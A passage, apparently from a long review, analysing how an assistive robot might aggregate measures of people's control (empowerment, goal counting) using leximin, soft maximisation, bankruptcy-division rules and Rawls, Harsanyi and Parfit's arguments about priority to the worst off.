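As ξ approaches zero, the ranking approaches a simple sum of everyone's bits. As ξ grows, it approaches leximin. To compare two plans, we can sort each plan's figures from lowest to highest and remove the equal figures at the start, which add the same amount to both sums. Suppose m figures remain in each plan, and the plan that ranks higher under leximin is ahead by d bits at the first of them. The higher-ranked plan's remaining sum is at most m times its largest term. The other plan's remaining sum is at least its own largest term, which is 2^(ξd) times as large as the higher-ranked plan's largest term. The objective therefore agrees with leximin whenever ξ is greater than log₂(m)/d.

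In the earlier example, A gives (2, 2, 2), B gives (2, 2.5, 4) and C gives (1.9, 6, 6), and leximin picks B.

| ξ | P for plan A | P for plan B | P for plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.74 | C |
| 3 | 4.42 | 5.55 | 5.70 | C |
| 4 | 6.42 | 7.67 | 7.60 | B |

The switch happens at ξ ≈ 3.65. Below that, the large gains to persons 2 and 3 outweigh person 1's loss of 0.1 bits. The plan (0, 3, 3), which the headcount rule ranks above B, comes last for every positive ξ.

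No finite ξ matches leximin for every pair of plans, because d can be as small as we like. This mismatch is an advantage when the robot's estimates are noisy. Small errors can make leximin choose (2, 2.5, 2.5) over (2, 6, 6), but at ξ = 3 the objective picks the second plan unless the errors are large. If only the estimate for person 1 under the second plan is wrong, it has to be about 0.25 bits too low to change the choice.

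Sakamoto's dilemma about tiny gains and large losses also applies to this objective. Copying the whole group multiplies every sum by the same number, so the ranking satisfies replication invariance. With a finite ξ, the objective gives up unlimited priority for the badly off. For example, at ξ = 1, raising one person from 0.9 to 1.9 bits lowers the objective if 363 people with 8 bits each lose a quarter of a bit. A higher ξ increases the number of people required, but that number remains finite.

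### Dividing a resource

Heitzig and Potham also predict how a robot with this objective would divide a resource, such as money or its own time, between two people. The split depends on how much control each amount gives a person. If each extra unit adds no more bits of control than the one before, the robot prefers an equal split. It still does if later units add somewhat more than earlier ones, but not if the increase is too steep.

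The supplement to the 2025 paper works through an example in which power increases steeply with a person's share. Two people share one unit, a person who receives the amount m gets m² bits of power, and ξ is 1. An equal split gives each person 0.25 bits and a sum of 1.68. Giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with 0, for a sum of 1.5. The robot prefers the lower sum, so it gives one person everything. It would do the same at ξ = 3 but would split the unit equally at ξ = 4. Maximin and leximin choose the equal split whatever the value of ξ. With a slightly different formula, in which a person's power falls without limit as their share approaches zero, Heitzig and Potham find that one person gets about 14 percent of the unit.

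They regard equal splits as the more typical outcome and support this with a model of what money can do, in which the world has many yes-or-no features, each controlled by a separate agent. Each agent sets its feature by flipping a coin unless someone pays it one unit to choose a particular side. A person's possible goals are all the combinations of features they might want. Extra money does not have steadily rising or falling returns in this model, but the robot still divides an even number of units equally.

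Control can have steep returns in practice. Half a wheelchair ramp is useless, so a robot with material for one ramp should not split it between two homes. Maximin would rank splitting the material and building one ramp equally if the person without a ramp has the same control either way. Leximin and this objective would both build the ramp. They choose differently when a split gives each person a little control, as in the m² example.

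### Compared with a floor and a fallback rule

Because the objective has no threshold, it can never be infeasible. The robot can score any plan it has and needs no separate rule for conflicts. However, the objective doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum level of control. If three people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, the sum is 1.5. If they instead have 0, 3 and 3 bits, the sum is 1.25. The objective favours the lower sum, which leaves one person with no control.

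Using the score as a constraint, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, does not automatically solve this. A robot limited to actions that are not expected to lower long-term aggregate power may still change power levels from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 3, 3) if the new levels last. The abstract of a 2025 seminar talk on Heitzig and Potham's work describes a full maximizer as "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its world model, but this guarantee applies to aggregate power and does not protect each individual.

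A designer could guarantee everyone at least the floor by requiring P to be at least ξ times the floor, because no single person's term can exceed the whole sum. But this requirement is stricter than necessary. With ξ = 3 and a floor of 2 bits, P must be at least 6, and three people with equal control need about 2.5 bits each to reach that. The requirement can also be impossible to meet, so the AI would still need a fallback.

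The robot might not choose the plan with the highest score, because it maximizes softly, which means it chooses at random but is more likely to pick better plans. In a single choice among plans A, B and C, with ξ = 3, a maximization strength of 5 and the other parameters set to 1, it picks C about 62 percent of the time, B 37 percent and A 1 percent. If (0, 3, 3) were also available, the chance of the robot picking it would be less than one in a hundred million.

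The result also depends on whether the objective combines people or moments first. In the ward with one trolley, (1, 3) and (3, 1) have the same P. If those figures describe each hour separately, leaving the trolley outside the same door all day scores as well as moving it every hour, because the objective combines people at each moment first. The capability formula reduces this effect, since it already counts a place that will open up in an hour, at a discount. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the reverse order, which combines each person's power over time first. With ξ = 3 and the uncertainty parameter at 1, that version gives taking turns a higher score. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people first mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to treat P as a reward at each step.

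### Is the inequality aversion too strong?

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and single out the corollary about the last bit. They argue that the idea of minimal individual rights can motivate such strong protection. On this view, each person is entitled to decide at least some matters for themselves, even when others would benefit from taking the decision away.

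The defence supports giving everyone some control, but it fits the formula only loosely. A minimal right to control would normally hold against any number of people, but the formula's protection runs out at 2^ξ − 1 others. Such a right would also single out a basic set of choices, whereas the formula protects a person's tenth bit against someone with equal control as firmly as it protects their last bit. The formula also lets the robot take a person's only bit if someone who has none would get 2 bits instead, since (0, 2) scores higher than (1, 0) for every ξ. Leximin has the same fault, because both rules are anonymous and so ignore who had the bit first. A separate floor for each person comes closer to a minimal right, at least when the floors can all be met.

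### The only experiment had one human

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small gridworld, a simulated grid of square cells. A locked door blocked the one human's path, and the robot did not know which cell the human wanted to reach. The robot learned only from the human power metric, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

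The result suggests that a robot can learn helpful behaviour from the individual measure without guessing a goal. But with one person, the sum has a single term, so changing ξ would not affect how the robot ranks situations at any one moment.

No published experiment has yet tested the aggregate on two or more people whose control conflicts. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but a companion paper is planned on estimating the metrics at scale and testing the approach. In the closest follow-up so far, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulate 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, each with a single human, and present the one-human case as the basis for a later extension to several. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulate a user and a bystander but do not examine objectives that combine the two people's empowerment.

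Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drop Heitzig and Potham's requirement that at least one possible goal hold in every state, which would matter for such a test. The requirement keeps a person's power from falling below 0 bits. Without it, a person who cannot attain any goal has a power of minus infinity, and one such person would make the sum infinite however well everyone else fared. If every available plan left someone in that position, P could not rank the plans, much as the Nash product fails when someone has 0 bits under every plan.

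## Worked calculations: how the measure of control decides who is protected

Every rule discussed so far starts from a list of numbers, one for each person. The choice of how to calculate those numbers can change who counts as worst off.

Leximin ranks plans the same way whether control is measured in bits or in outcomes. This holds only if the designer applies the same increasing function to everyone's control and each plan's result is certain. Real measurements often fail to meet one or both of these conditions.

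### Errors that affect one person

Suppose a patient controls her room mainly by voice. She has 14 spoken commands and two buttons, each with a different result, so she can choose among 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. Her assistant counts only physical actions, so it credits her with the two buttons, or 1 bit. It correctly measures a second patient's control at 3 bits. The assistant could replace the first patient's microphone with two more buttons, which would leave her with four outcomes, or 2 bits.

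| Plan | Voice user, true (bits) | Voice user, as measured (bits) | Second patient (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the microphone | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Replace it with two buttons | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On the measured figures, leximin requires replacing the microphone, because that raises the lowest figure from 1 to 2. On the true figures, it requires keeping the microphone, because the lowest figure is then 3 rather than 2. The patient gets priority as the worst-off person and loses three quarters of her outcomes as a result. If both floors are 3 bits, keeping the microphone meets both, and they look impossible to meet only because of the measurement error.

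The opposite error, overestimating a person's control, can make them lose priority. Empowerment counts only results that the person can perceive, so a silent display with eight settings gives a blind patient 0 bits. An assistant that assumes everyone can see might credit the patient with 3 bits, and leximin would then give priority to somebody else.

Such errors are hard to avoid when an assistant serves people it barely knows. Yang and colleagues point out that protecting several bystanders may require an unrealistic amount of knowledge about what each of them can do. Their own estimate records only the square where a person ends up, so a spoken command adds nothing to the speaker's measured control unless it changes where the speaker can go. Goal counting needs a model of how each person pursues goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees hold for the real person only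 as far as that model is accurate. People whose control is underestimated can also gain priority at other people's expense, which gives people a reason to hide their options.

### Different measures, different worst-off people

Even without errors, who is worst off can depend on the measure used. In the earlier example, a choice between two coin tosses counted as 1 bit of empowerment but 0 bits in goal counting with ζ = 2.

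Suppose one patient has the two coin tosses, and a second has a switch with two positions that does what the patient wants 90 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The switch gives 0.53 bits of empowerment, and log₂(2 × 0.9²), or 0.70 bits, in goal counting. Leximin would protect a different patient under each measure, because the patient with the switch has less empowerment (0.53 bits compared with 1), while the patient with the coins has less control by goal counting (0 bits compared with 0.70).

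The answer also depends on ζ. Goal counting gives 2 − ζ bits with the coins and about 1 − 0.15ζ with the switch, so the patient with the coins is worse off only if ζ is above about 1.18. Heitzig and Potham derive ζ > 1 from an axiom that ranks reliable goals above unreliable ones, but the axiom doesn't fix the value. They propose 2 for reasons of symmetry. If chance picks one of k goals whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which at ζ = 2 is the negative of the log₂ k bits that a free choice among the goals would give. This symmetry has little to do with how much worse an unreliable switch is for a patient.

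The measures often disagree, even in situations that weren't designed to make them disagree. In their random one-step situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gave a person eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a goal. They compared empowerment with a quantity that ranks situations in the same order as goal-based power. The average Kendall rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures ordered roughly one pair of situations in five differently. Agreement was more likely in this test because every influence was useful for at least one goal. The test also used ζ = 1, where goal counting does not penalize unreliability.

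Another difficulty with goal counting is that someone has to decide what counts as one goal. Suppose one patient can visit any of eight rooms, and another can only choose among 32 songs. If each song is a separate goal, the second patient has 5 bits and the first has 3. If "listening to music" is a single goal, the second patient has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they consider is to make every possible state of the world a goal. The count then depends on whether the world model distinguishes a ward where one song is playing from a ward where another is.

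Empowerment needs no list of goals, but it comes in two versions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates potential empowerment, the most influence a person could have from a given position, from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular way of behaving produces. A patient who could visit eight places but always goes to the garden has 3 bits of potential empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment. A patient who is confined to two rooms and picks one at random has 1 bit of each. Leximin applied to effective empowerment would give priority to the first patient, even though that patient has far more places to go.

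Ji and colleagues also prove that high potential empowerment can come with little ability to adapt to a new task. In worlds with finitely many states, it guarantees some ability to adapt if no kind of task is likelier than another; otherwise it may provide none. In continuous worlds, empowerment can be unlimited while the ability to adapt is arbitrarily small.

### When more options mean less control

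Goal counting can also fall as a person's options increase, because people make mistakes. Suppose a person faces k options and is w times as likely to pick the one they want as any particular other one. The chance that they pick the right one is w/(w + k − 1), so their power is

I = log₂ [ k × (w / (w + k − 1))^ζ ]

Adding an option raises the first factor and lowers the second. The two effects balance when k = (w − 1)/(ζ − 1), which Heitzig and Potham give as the approximate menu size their robot would choose. They write w as e^β, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With w = 9 and ζ = 2, the best menu has eight options.

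| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment (bits) | Goal counting (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 75% | 2 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 56% | 3 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 38% | 4 | 1.17 |
| 32 | 23% | 5 | 0.70 |

Empowerment rises with every added option because its formula assumes the best possible way of choosing and ignores mistakes. If an assistant cuts this person's menu from 32 options to eight, the person loses 2 bits of empowerment but gains 0.64 by the other measure. A fallback rule could therefore count the same change as reducing the person's control or increasing it, depending on which measure it uses.

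The table also shows that this person can never have more than 1.34 bits by goal counting, so they could not reach a floor of 3 bits even if nobody else were on the ward. To reach 3 bits, they would have to be about 31 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. A uniform floor may thus be easy to meet for one person and impossible for another solely because of the robot's estimates of how well each of them chooses. If the robot underestimates w as 5, it will offer four options instead of eight, and the person will have less control than they could have had.

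### Averages

When results are certain, leximin ranks plans the same way whether we measure control in bits or in outcomes, but when they are uncertain, the choice of measure can change the ranking. Suppose one plan leaves a person with four outcomes for certain, and another gives them an even chance of one outcome or nine. If we average outcomes, the gamble is better, by 5 to 4. If we average bits, the certain plan is better, by 2 to about 1.58. If a second person has 64 outcomes under both plans, leximin ranks the gamble higher when we average outcomes and the certain plan higher when we average bits.

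The logarithm causes the reversal. The ninth outcome adds as much to an average of outcomes as the second does, but far less to an average of bits. The gamble's average of 1.58 bits is equivalent to having three outcomes for certain, rather than the five given by averaging outcomes. The objective in the previous section is even more cautious. For one person at a single future moment, with ξ and the other aversion parameters set to 1, it averages the reciprocals of the numbers of outcomes, which makes the gamble worth only 1.8 outcomes.

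In goal counting, the value of ζ can determine which plan wins before any bits are averaged. Suppose the single outcome in the bad case is also one of the nine in the good case. Before the result is known, the person is certain to be able to reach that goal and has a 50 percent chance of being able to reach any one of the other eight. Ignoring the discount for delay, the sum is 1 + 8 × (1/2)^ζ. This is 5 when ζ is 1, which matches the average of outcomes, and 3 when ζ is 2, which matches the average of bits. The certain plan has a sum of 4, so it wins whenever ζ is above about 1.42.

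A designer must also decide whether to average each person's control over the possible outcomes before looking for the worst-off person. In the ward with one trolley, a robot could toss a coin to decide which door to block, which leaves the patients with (1, 3) or (3, 1) bits. It could also leave the trolley where it partly blocks both doors, which gives (1.5, 1.5). If we average first, the coin toss gives (2, 2), and leximin ranks it higher. If we look at the worst-off patient in each outcome, leximin ranks the middle position higher, because the coin toss always leaves one patient with 1 bit.

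### Levels, shortfalls or proportions

When people have different floors, giving priority to the worst off can mean at least three things. Suppose a robot can divide 5 bits of control freely between two people, whose floors are 2 and 6 bits.

- Equal levels, capped at the floors, give (2, 3). Without the cap, maximin and leximin would give (2.5, 2.5), which puts the first person above their floor while the second is 3.5 bits short.
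- Equal shortfalls give (0.5, 4.5), with each person 1.5 bits below their floor.
- Equal proportions give (1.25, 3.75), or 62.5 percent of each floor.

Economists have studied the same arithmetic in the problem of dividing a bankrupt estate among creditors whose claims exceed it. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1982) introduced the formal model. In one of O'Neill's solutions, the claimants arrive in random order, and each takes their full claim or whatever is left. Here, the result is (2, 3) if the first person arrives first and (0, 5) if the second does, so the average is (1, 4).

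Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, used a different method that gives the same answer for two people. Each person concedes whatever they do not claim, and the two split the rest equally. The first person claims only 2 of the 5 bits, so concedes 3. The second concedes nothing, and each gets 1 of the remaining 2. Aumann and Maschler proved that for larger groups, only one rule gives shares that stay the same when any two claimants pool what they received and divide it again by this method.

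Thomson's 2003 survey, *Axiomatic and Game-Theoretic Analysis of Bankruptcy and Taxation Problems*, collects the axioms that distinguish these rules. One axiom requires that the division stay the same when a claim larger than the estate is reduced to the size of the estate. This axiom fits control floors well, because a floor of 6 bits cannot be met when only 5 are available, and floors count as jointly unsatisfiable only if each can be met alone.

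| Method | Floors of 2 and 6 | Floors of 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal levels, capped | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Equal shortfalls | (0.5, 4.5) | (1, 4) |
| Equal proportions | (1.25, 3.75) | (1.43, 3.57) |
| O'Neill; Aumann and Maschler | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Equal shortfalls and equal proportions both give the second person more because of a floor that nobody could meet. Capped equal levels is the only rule that satisfies the cutting axiom, treats people with equal claims equally, and gives the same result whether the robot divides the estate all at once or in two instalments as they arrive.

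A mirror-image argument supports equal shortfalls. The robot can first give each person whatever would be left if everyone else's floor were met in full, then divide the remainder by the same rule, and the result doesn't change. Here the second person would first receive 3 bits, because the first person's floor uses only 2 of the 5. Equal shortfalls is the only rule that has this property, gives equal amounts to people with equal claims, and under which the robot can use an earlier division as the new claims if the estate turns out smaller than expected.

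The case for equal proportions is that nobody gains by splitting or merging claims. Suppose the second person registers three floors of 2 bits each, for their room, their meals and their visitors. Capped equal levels then gives 1.25 bits to each of the four floors, which raises the second person's total from 3 to 3.75. Their total falls from 4.5 to 3.75 under equal shortfalls and stays at 3.75 under equal proportions. People usually cannot merge claims, but a designer can easily split one person's floor into several smaller ones.

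We can't tell from these results which axiom matters most when the estate is control. Creditors' claims are all debts, but one person's floor may be higher because of a medical need and another's because they asked for more. A robot also divides corridors, hours and permissions rather than bits, so it often can't split them exactly. If the floors are equal, all the methods give each person 2.5 bits, so the choice of axiom doesn't affect the split.

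When leximin compares shortfalls, it no longer gives the same result in bits as in outcomes. The floors of 2 and 6 bits are 4 and 64 outcomes. Even if the second person gets all 5 bits, they have 32 outcomes and fall 32 short, while the first person has one outcome and falls only 3 short. Leximin on shortfalls in outcomes therefore gives everything to the second person, whereas the same rule in bits gives (0.5, 4.5). Giving each person the same proportion of their floor in outcomes also produces (0.5, 4.5), because falling 1.5 bits below either floor divides the number of outcomes by about 2.8.

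### How far ahead to look

Control also depends on how much time a person has to use it. Salge and colleagues observe that if we look only one step ahead, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. If we look very far ahead, an agent in a maze of 100 squares can reach all of them from anywhere, so every position has the same empowerment.

Between these extremes, two people can swap places in the ranking. Suppose one person stands in the middle of a closed room of three by three squares, and another stands at the dead end of a long corridor. Each can stand still or move one square at a time.

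| Steps ahead | Squares in reach, closed room | Squares in reach, corridor | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Person in the corridor |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | Person in the corridor |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | Person in the room |

With the three-step horizon that Yang and colleagues used, leximin would give the person who can walk out of the corridor priority over the person who is locked in. A longer horizon would reverse the priority but give less weight to obstacles that matter now. A discount factor avoids a sharp cut-off and sets the timescale in the version that Ji and colleagues study, but its value still has to be chosen. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and ζ = 2, a goal ten steps away adds only about 0.12 to the sum in goal counting, compared with 1 for a goal that already holds.

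Estimates of a person's control over a long horizon can be too low if they treat all action sequences as equally likely. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a dead end. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and many of them lead to the dead end, so such an estimate misses much of the control a person has in the better states. In an extreme case where 31 of the 32 sequences end in one state and the last ends in another, the estimate is 0.2 bits. The true empowerment is 1 bit, because a person who knows which sequence is different can choose either result.

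### Compared with what

The examples so far measure control as a level, but a designer can also measure it as a change from what a reference policy would have left the person. Suppose the reference policy leaves two people with (1, 6), and the robot can choose between (2, 5) and (3, 3.5). Leximin applied to levels picks the second plan, because its lowest figure is 3 and the first plan's is 2. The changes are (+1, −1) for the first plan and (+2, −2.5) for the second, so leximin applied to changes picks the first. Subtracting a different baseline from each person's figure breaks the condition that the same function is applied to everyone's control, and here it protects the person who has more control under the reference policy.

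The choice of reference policy matters as much as the choice to use one. Suppose a box traps a bystander in a corner with 0 bits of control, and moving it would give the bystander 3 bits. If the reference is an assistant that does nothing, a robot that leaves the box in place has caused no loss. If the reference is an assistant that acts at random, as in Yang and colleagues' work, and it would free the bystander a third of the time, the same robot has caused an average loss of 1 bit. Yang and colleagues found such a case in their simulations and call it disempowerment by omission. With a measure based on levels, we can see that the bystander has no control without choosing a reference policy.

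A baseline can also change over time. The constraint that Heitzig and Potham suggest could compare a person's future power with its present level or with its starting level. If an accident reduces the person's control from 3 bits to 2, a robot that uses the present level has to preserve only 2 bits, while a robot that uses the starting level has to restore the third if it can. With the present level as the baseline, a series of accidents could therefore keep lowering the amount of control the robot must preserve, without the robot ever violating the constraint.

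### Which choices rest on principle

The purpose of a floor settles some of these questions. A measure that doesn't count a spoken command as an action is inaccurate. A floor protects what people could do, so it should use potential empowerment or reachable goals, and a patient who likes routine should not register as powerless. It should also apply to a person's level of control rather than the change from a reference policy, because a person who was trapped before the assistant arrived is still below the floor. Changes from a reference policy are useful for working out what harm the assistant has caused. If the floor must hold at every moment, the designer should check each possible result separately.

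The choice between levels, shortfalls and proportions depends on why the floors differ. If one patient's floor is higher because they need more options to be equally safe, there is a good case for measuring each person against their own floor. If it is higher because they bargained harder, comparing levels is easier to defend. A designer can use the axioms to see the consequences of each method, but not to find out where the floors came from.

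The other choices, such as ζ = 2, a ten-step horizon or a particular list of goals, are largely conventions that nobody has derived from anything people value about control. A convention does no harm if the result stays the same across its plausible range, which a designer can check by repeating the calculation. In the example with the coins and the switch, the same patient is worst off for every ζ above 1.18. In the example with the closed room and the corridor, one person is worst off with a seven-step horizon and the other with a nine-step horizon. No principle favours either horizon, but leximin would still give one of the two people absolute priority.

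## Thought experiments: levelling down and the cost to everyone else

Even a designer who trusts the control measure must decide whether the person with the least control should have absolute priority. Philosophers have tested such priority mainly with imagined cases, most of them about income, medicine or education. A case like this applies to control only if it still supports the same conclusion when we replace the money or medicine with bits.

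### Rawls's argument for maximin

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people who must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about the world but not their own talents, wealth or social position. Rawls argues that they would choose the principles someone would pick if an enemy were going to assign their place. Suppose three options have the possible results (−7, 8, 12), (−8, 7, 14) and (5, 6, 8), depending on circumstances nobody can predict. The maximin rule picks the third option because its worst result is 5, while the other two could lead to −7 or −8.

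Rawls accepts that maximin is usually a poor guide to uncertain choices. He thinks it suits the choice in the original position because the people choosing cannot estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he later gave the first reason only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two.

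The argument is weaker when no option meets everyone's floor. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, points out that a cautious rule cannot improve the options it chooses from, so maximin guarantees everyone a satisfactory minimum only if some option already provides one. Rawls can assume such an option exists because his theory is for societies with moderate scarcity, where there is enough to meet everyone's basic needs. A fallback rule is needed only when there is no such option. If the floors are 3 bits and the best guarantee is 2 bits, people have good reason to care about getting more than the guarantee.

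In the three-plan example, plan A gives three people control levels of (2, 2, 2), B gives (2, 2.5, 4) and C gives (1.9, 6, 6). Someone who did not know which person they would be could reasonably refuse a plan that gives (0, 3, 3), because it leaves one person with no control. But the worst-off person has almost as much control under C as under B, so the fear of an unacceptable result is no reason to prefer B. Rawls's reasoning therefore counts against leaving someone with no control, but it does not support leximin's choice of B over C.

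The maximin argument better supports having floors in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls uses it mainly to defend basic liberties and a guaranteed social minimum. He needs other arguments for the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

Rawls also limits the difference principle to a society's basic institutions. It compares representative members of social groups rather than particular individuals, and it measures how they fare by primary goods, such as opportunities, income and wealth, which people want whatever their other aims. Rawls counts "powers" among these goods, but he means the legal powers that come with an office, not a general ability to affect what happens. Bits of control are closer to his liberties and opportunities than to income, but they are not on his list.

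### Small gains at a high price

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected utility. If utility rises in proportion to bits, this rule favours C, which averages 4.6 bits, over B, which averages 2.8. It also ranks (0, 3, 3) equal to A, since both average 2.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues against the difference principle using small imagined societies. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi holds that under the difference principle the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, but that according to common sense the doctor should treat the otherwise healthy one.

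This case does not count against leximin if leximin compares the results of each choice. Whoever goes without the drug dies now, so the worst-off person fares equally badly either way. Leximin then compares the survivors and favors treating the healthy patient, who would live much longer. Harsanyi gets the opposite answer because he asks who is worse off before the doctor decides. To avoid this problem, a designer can rank plans by the control they would leave people with, not the control people have when the robot chooses.

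Harsanyi's second case is harder to answer. A society can spend its spare resources either on advanced mathematics lessons for an exceptionally gifted person or on training that might teach someone with a severe intellectual disability to tie their shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off either way, so maximin and leximin both choose the training.

Rawls has two possible replies. He confines his theory to people whose needs and abilities fall within a normal range, which sets aside health care and mental capacity. Within that range, he would spend money on education wherever it most improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured, even if that means paying more attention to gifted students. Neither reply helps much with control floors. The first leaves out people with disabilities, who are among those who most need a floor. The second relies on one person's gains benefiting others,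 but giving a patient control over a door usually gives the patient in the next room no more control.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives an extreme version of the objection. Maximin appears to require medical procedures that could keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if their cost reduces everyone else to poverty.

Rawls discusses a similar objection, in which the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars depends on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such choices do not arise in practice, because the social institutions that bring large gains to the better off normally help the worst off too. Arrow finds this implausible, since a government can easily help the rich at the expense of the poor by cutting top tax rates and welfare payments together. Arrow adds that if everyone's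 prospects did rise and fall together, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies.

Rawls's reply is weaker still for a robot that allocates control. His reply needs people's prospects to improve together, but in the ward with one trolley, clearing one patient's door blocks the other's. A robot that can also change locks, schedules and permissions may be able to produce many of the combinations that Rawls thinks institutions rule out.

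Measuring control instead of income makes the problem worse. Arrow mentions a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. An income measure treats this person as being as well off as a healthy person with the same pay. It misses the disadvantage, but it also prevents unlimited resources from going to an expensive medical need. A control measure takes disability into account, so it needs some other limit.

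### Institution or single decision?

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls separates his principle of justice from the maximin rule for uncertain choices and defends the principle on independent grounds. Harsanyi quotes the paper's answer to the medical and educational cases, which is that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. He replies that the cases do not depend on scale. A country must also decide whether to give scarce medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most seriously ill, and its decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asks how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

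A fallback rule resembles both an institution and a single decision. A designer adopts it in advance, it may run in many homes, and people may live with it for years. But each time it operates, it settles a conflict between particular people, much like the doctor's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the caution of Rawls's choosers on the grounds that their choice of a society's basic structure is permanent and shapes everything else in their lives, but a designer can update a fallback rule after a month.

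Suppose three residents face the choice between B and C every week and take turns in the three positions. If the robot always picks B, each resident averages 2.8 bits. If it always picks C, each averages 4.6. The robot therefore picks C if it applies maximin to the standing policy, but B if it applies maximin to each week's decision. If the same resident is always in the first position, it picks B even when it applies maximin to the policy, because that resident averages 2 bits under B and 1.9 under C.

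The resemblance to an institution is therefore a reason to judge fallback rules by how they treat people over time, and maximin may not be the best rule by that standard. As with taking turns, a good average does not guarantee that everyone's control stays above the minimum at every moment, but here the worst moment under C is only 0.1 bits below the worst moment under B.

### Levelling down

Harsanyi and Arrow object that maximin demands too much from other people for too small a gain. In levelling down, other people lose and nobody gains. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) says that if inequality is bad in itself, removing the eyes of everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even if it did nothing for the blind. He calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

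The objection applies to people who believe that inequality in itself makes an outcome worse. Those whom Parfit calls strong egalitarians think a gain in equality can make an outcome better overall even if it benefits nobody, so they could prefer A to B. Moderate egalitarians think B is better overall but A is better in one respect. Parfit (2012) argues that the objection still applies to moderates, because a moral theory can be wrong about what counts in an outcome's favour even if it ranks the outcomes correctly overall.

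Some egalitarians accept the implication. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he would not blind anybody. Temkin (2003) argues that giving priority to the worse off is no substitute for valuing equality. Parfit himself thought the levelling down objection had great force but was not decisive.

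There are two ways to avoid the levelling-down objection. One is to value equality only as a matter of how people should treat each other, and to see a reason to reduce inequality only when this helps the worse off. The other is to give priority to people because they have little, regardless of what others have. Parfit compares people who have little to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

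Possible fallback rules differ in the same way:

- A rule that minimizes the gap between the most and least control prefers A to B. It ranks (0, 0, 0) level with A.
- Maximin ranks A and B equally, so a robot that breaks ties at random would choose A half the time.
- Leximin chooses B and, because it satisfies strong Pareto, never levels down if the control figures are accurate.

Parfit finds all three answers in Rawls's book. Rawls writes that an equal distribution is preferable unless another would make both people better off, draws a diagram that treats cases where only one person gains as ties, and also states the leximin version. Parfit concludes that Rawls's main arguments support leximin. Rawls thought the difference between calling these cases ties and applying leximin would rarely matter, because when the better off stand to gain a lot, there is usually some way to help the worst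 off too.

Unlike income, control can include direct power over another person, which can make levelling down look worse than it is. Suppose person 3's extra control in plan B includes a remote lock for person 1's door. If the robot predicts that person 3 will never use it, person 1 has 2 bits in both plans, and choosing A looks like pure levelling down. But person 1 may have good reason to prefer A, because under B their control depends on person 3's goodwill. Parfit mentions being in another person's power as one of the bad effects of inequality, which people can object to without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. A measure based on what others could do, rather than only on what they are likely to do, would be higher for person 1 under A than under B.

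### Neglect of everyone else

Leximin never levels down, but that does not help persons 2 and 3 when the choice is between B and C. Leximin picks B, which leaves them with 3.5 and 2 fewer bits than C would, and leaves person 1 with a tenth of a bit more. This is not levelling down, because person 1 gains something, but people whose views avoid Parfit's objection can still find it unacceptable.

Leximin can also require a large loss for a small gain when the worst-off person is unaffected. Hubin compares two distributions of primary goods among three people, (5, 6, 8) and (5, 5, 36). Leximin ranks the first higher, although the worst-off person gets 5 in both and the best-off person loses 28 so that the person in the middle can gain 1.

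Parfit doubts that anyone who does not value equality can justify giving the worst off absolute priority. If only people's own levels matter, it is hard to see why the smallest gain to the worst off should outweigh any loss to others. He suggests a different defence, which he credits to the philosopher Brian Barry. It starts from equal shares and allows departures only if they do not make the worst off worse off. In the example, A is the equal division. Person 1 could veto C, which leaves them 0.1 bits below their equal share, but could not veto B.

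This explains why the size of person 1's loss does not matter, but it needs an argument that equal control is the right starting point. That may be plausible for two patients who share a corridor, but is less so for a resident and a visitor in the resident's home.

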